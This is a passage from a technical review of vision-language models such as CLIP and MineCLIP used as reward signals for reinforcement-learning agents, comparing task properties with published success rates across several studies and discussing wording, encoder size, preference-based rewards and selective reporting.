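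Neither "near" in Playhouse nor "a yellow object close to a blue object" in the puck task requires the encoder to track which object has which role, yet plain CLIP failed on the puck task. The camera may explain the difference. Both pucks seem to be in view nearly all the time, so recognising them doesn't show how far apart they are. In Playhouse, two objects seldom appear in one picture unless they are close together, because the objects are spread around a house, so recognising both may be enough. This explanation is a guess, and the yes-or-no reward probably helped too.

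The Playhouse results also suggest that agents can improve on tasks that take several steps. Picking up and placing an object takes at least two steps after the agent finds it, and agents still improved. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, agents given only a matching score failed to close a window or open a door, though each task takes one step. Agents did do poorly on Huang and colleagues' Minigrid task, where the order of several steps matters. But that task also lacks most of the other properties that predict success, so the steps may not be the cause.

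### The tasks side by side

The table below combines these tasks with some from earlier studies. A plus means the task has the property, a minus means it doesn't, and a tilde means it partly does or the case is unclear. "Help" means a reward other than the matching score, or an encoder tuned to the task's environment. Where a Minecraft task has two rates, the first is from Fan and colleagues and the second from Jiang and colleagues, both using MineCLIP. ManiSkill is the robot simulator used in *Reward-Zero*.

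| Task | One frame | Large change | Plain caption | Photo-like | Can be held | One step | Help | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid kneels, realistic colours | + | + | + | + | + | + | none | 100% |
| Humanoid raises its arms | + | + | + | + | + | + | none | 100% |
| Phone: open an app | + | + | + | + | + | + | none | true reward rose |
| Humanoid puts hands on hips | + | − | + | + | + | + | none | 64% |
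| Humanoid crosses its arms | + | − | + | + | + | + | none | 0% |
| Humanoid stands on one leg | + | ~ | + | + | ~ | + | none | 0% |
| Humanoid kneels, original scene | + | + | + | − | + | + | none | 36% |
| Cart balances two poles | + | + | + | − | + | + | none | learned |
| Meta-World: open a door | + | + | + | − | + | + | none | 0% |
| Kitchen: microwave open | + | + | + | − | + | + | none | frames ranked below chance |
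| Kitchen: burner knob on | + | − | + | − | + | + | none | frames ranked below chance |
| Push a puck near another | + | − | − | − | + | + | none | failed |
| Stack a block on another | + | − | − | − | + | − | none | failed |
| Playhouse: find an object | + | + | + | ~ | + | + | none | true reward rose |
| Playhouse: put an object near another | + | − | − | ~ | + | − | none | true reward rose |
| Minecraft: dig a hole, plain CLIP | + | + | + | ~ | + | + | none | 0% |
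| Humanoid stands | + | + | + | − | + | + | task reward | return rose |
| Humanoid sits down | + | + | + | − | + | + | task reward | return fell |
| Humanoid runs | − | + | + | − | − | + | task reward | return fell |
| ManiSkill: four-legged robot walks to a target | + | + | − | − | + | + | dense reward | learned faster |
| Minecraft: milk a cow | ~ | − | + | − | ~ | + | tuned encoder, success reward | 65%, 84% |
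| Minecraft: fight a spider | − | + | + | − | − | − | tuned encoder, success reward | 81%, 83% |
| Minecraft: hunt a cow | − | + | + | − | − | − | tuned encoder, success reward | 84%, 12% |
| Minigrid: touch objects in order | − | − | − | − | − | − | tuned encoder, game reward | score fell |

All three tasks with six plus signs succeeded. The humanoid also managed three more poses that would get the same coding (standing up, the lotus position and the side splits). Results varied among tasks that lacked only the photo-like property. The cart balanced its poles, the humanoid sometimes knelt, the robot arm never opened the door, and using the sentence about the microwave to pick frames gave worse results than chance.

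The crossed-arms task lacks only one property and failed completely, while the Playhouse placing task lacks three and still improved. The coding is therefore a reasonable guide to which tasks are likely to succeed, but it predicts the results of the others poorly. The tasks it marks as likely to succeed come from only two research groups, and the humanoid tasks count as photo-like only because Rocamonde and colleagues changed the scene's colours.

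### The same task can give opposite results

With the released MineCLIP, Fan and colleagues' agents sheared sheep 12% of the time and hunted cows 84%. Jiang and colleagues' agents used the same encoder but sheared sheep 73% of the time and hunted cows 12%. The tasks come from the same collection, so all six properties are the same in both studies and can't explain the reversal.

Training probably explains much of the difference in success rates. Fan and colleagues trained one agent on four animal tasks and let it imitate its own best attempts. When they trained one agent on all twelve tasks by imitating successful attempts, shearing rose from 12% to 74% and cow hunting fell from 84% to 47%. Luck also matters. Jiang and colleagues' 12% for hunting cows has a standard error of 11 points, which is what one successful run and three failures would produce. A single success rate from three or four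 runs is therefore weak evidence about whether any property of a task affects success.

Other rewards can also hide what the matching score contributed. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, used the score only to prepare an agent. They plotted scores from three encoders, including CLIP, over expert episodes in RLBench, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. The scores were noisy and didn't rise smoothly, so they judged them unsuitable as a task reward. Before it met the real task, the agent instead practised on many instructions with the reward

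$$0.9 \times \text{novelty} + 0.1 \times \text{match}$$

where novelty is a bonus for situations whose outcome the agent can't yet predict, and the match usually came from R3M. The agent then learned each task from a hand-made reward. It learned faster than an agent without the preparation, and at least about as well as one prepared with the novelty bonus alone.

Adeniji and colleagues also replaced the instructions with snippets of Shakespeare. Without the novelty bonus, agents prepared on Shakespeare later learned to pick up a cup about as well as agents prepared on relevant instructions. The score evidently helped without describing the task, perhaps because any varied reward makes an agent try many movements. With the novelty bonus, agents prepared on relevant instructions did much better, so the words did matter in some cases.

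### Wording, encoder size and the form of the reward

A plain caption for a task's goal helps only if the experimenter finds it. In the phone experiments from *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, agents had to open apps on a simulated Android device. More descriptive templates, such as "Screenshot of [app] on Android", produced better agents than commands such as "Open [app]". The researchers suggest that captions on the web describe what is in a picture and seldom use verbs like "open". Cui and colleagues give "open the microwave" as an example of a language goal, so wording could explain some of their poor results with sentences.

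Encoder size can also determine whether a task succeeds. In Playhouse, increasing the encoder from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made the rewards more accurate on recorded attempts and improved the agents trained on those rewards. The humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest of four encoders. A failure with a small CLIP model from 2021 is therefore weak evidence that the same task would fail with a larger one.

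*RL-VLM-F* changes the form of the reward. A generative vision-language model sees two pictures from the agent's experience, describes how well each meets the goal, and then picks the better one or says that there is no clear difference. The program discards the undecided pairs and trains a small reward model $r$ on the rest. The probability that picture $x_1$ beats picture $x_0$ is

$$\frac{\exp(r(x_1))}{\exp(r(x_0)) + \exp(r(x_1))}$$

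and training adjusts $r$ to make the model's choices likely.

Wang and colleagues tested this on CartPole, three Meta-World tasks and three tasks with cloth, rope or water. They compared it with scores from CLIP and BLIP-2, with Sontakke and colleagues' video score, and with a method that prompts the generative model for a score between 0 and 1. They report that preferences led to substantially better policies than the alternatives. Some of the tasks involve relations, such as sweeping a cube into a hole, so a missing property may be a problem for similarity scores but not for every reward based on images and a sentence. The generative models they used, GPT-4V and Gemini, are also far weaker than today's.

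Wang and colleagues argue that the accuracy of similarity scores depends on how the goal is worded and how closely the agent's images resemble the encoder's training data. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) repeats this view. These two factors fit the results of the kneeling and phone experiments, but neither explains why a humanoid with realistic colours, given a goal in one simple sentence, never crossed its arms.

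### Failures that aren't about the score, and failures nobody reports

Some tasks are too hard for the agent whatever the reward. In Minecraft, agents with MineCLIP never beat an enderman, a monster that can teleport. But agents with the hand-written dense reward won only 0.3% of the time, so that failure isn't evidence against MineCLIP. The humanoid with round feet may have failed to stand on one leg for a similar reason. Mahmoudieh and colleagues avoid this problem by including a comparison with a reward based on true positions. Without such a comparison, a failure is hard to interpret.

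The outcomes in the table also measure different things. One person judged the humanoid from videos, a program checked whether the cow was dead, MineCLIP itself was used to detect the hole, and Cui and colleagues counted well-chosen frames without training an agent on the sentences. The 100% for kneeling is for one selected policy, while the Minecraft rates average over several training runs, including bad ones.

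Researchers also choose which tasks to publish. Rocamonde and colleagues included the three poses that didn't work well, but researchers can easily drop a task that fails in a trial run before they write a paper. Published tasks therefore probably make these rewards look more reliable than they are. This effect is probably strongest for the tasks with six plus signs, where an experimenter would be most inclined to blame a failure on the set-up, adjust the camera and try again.
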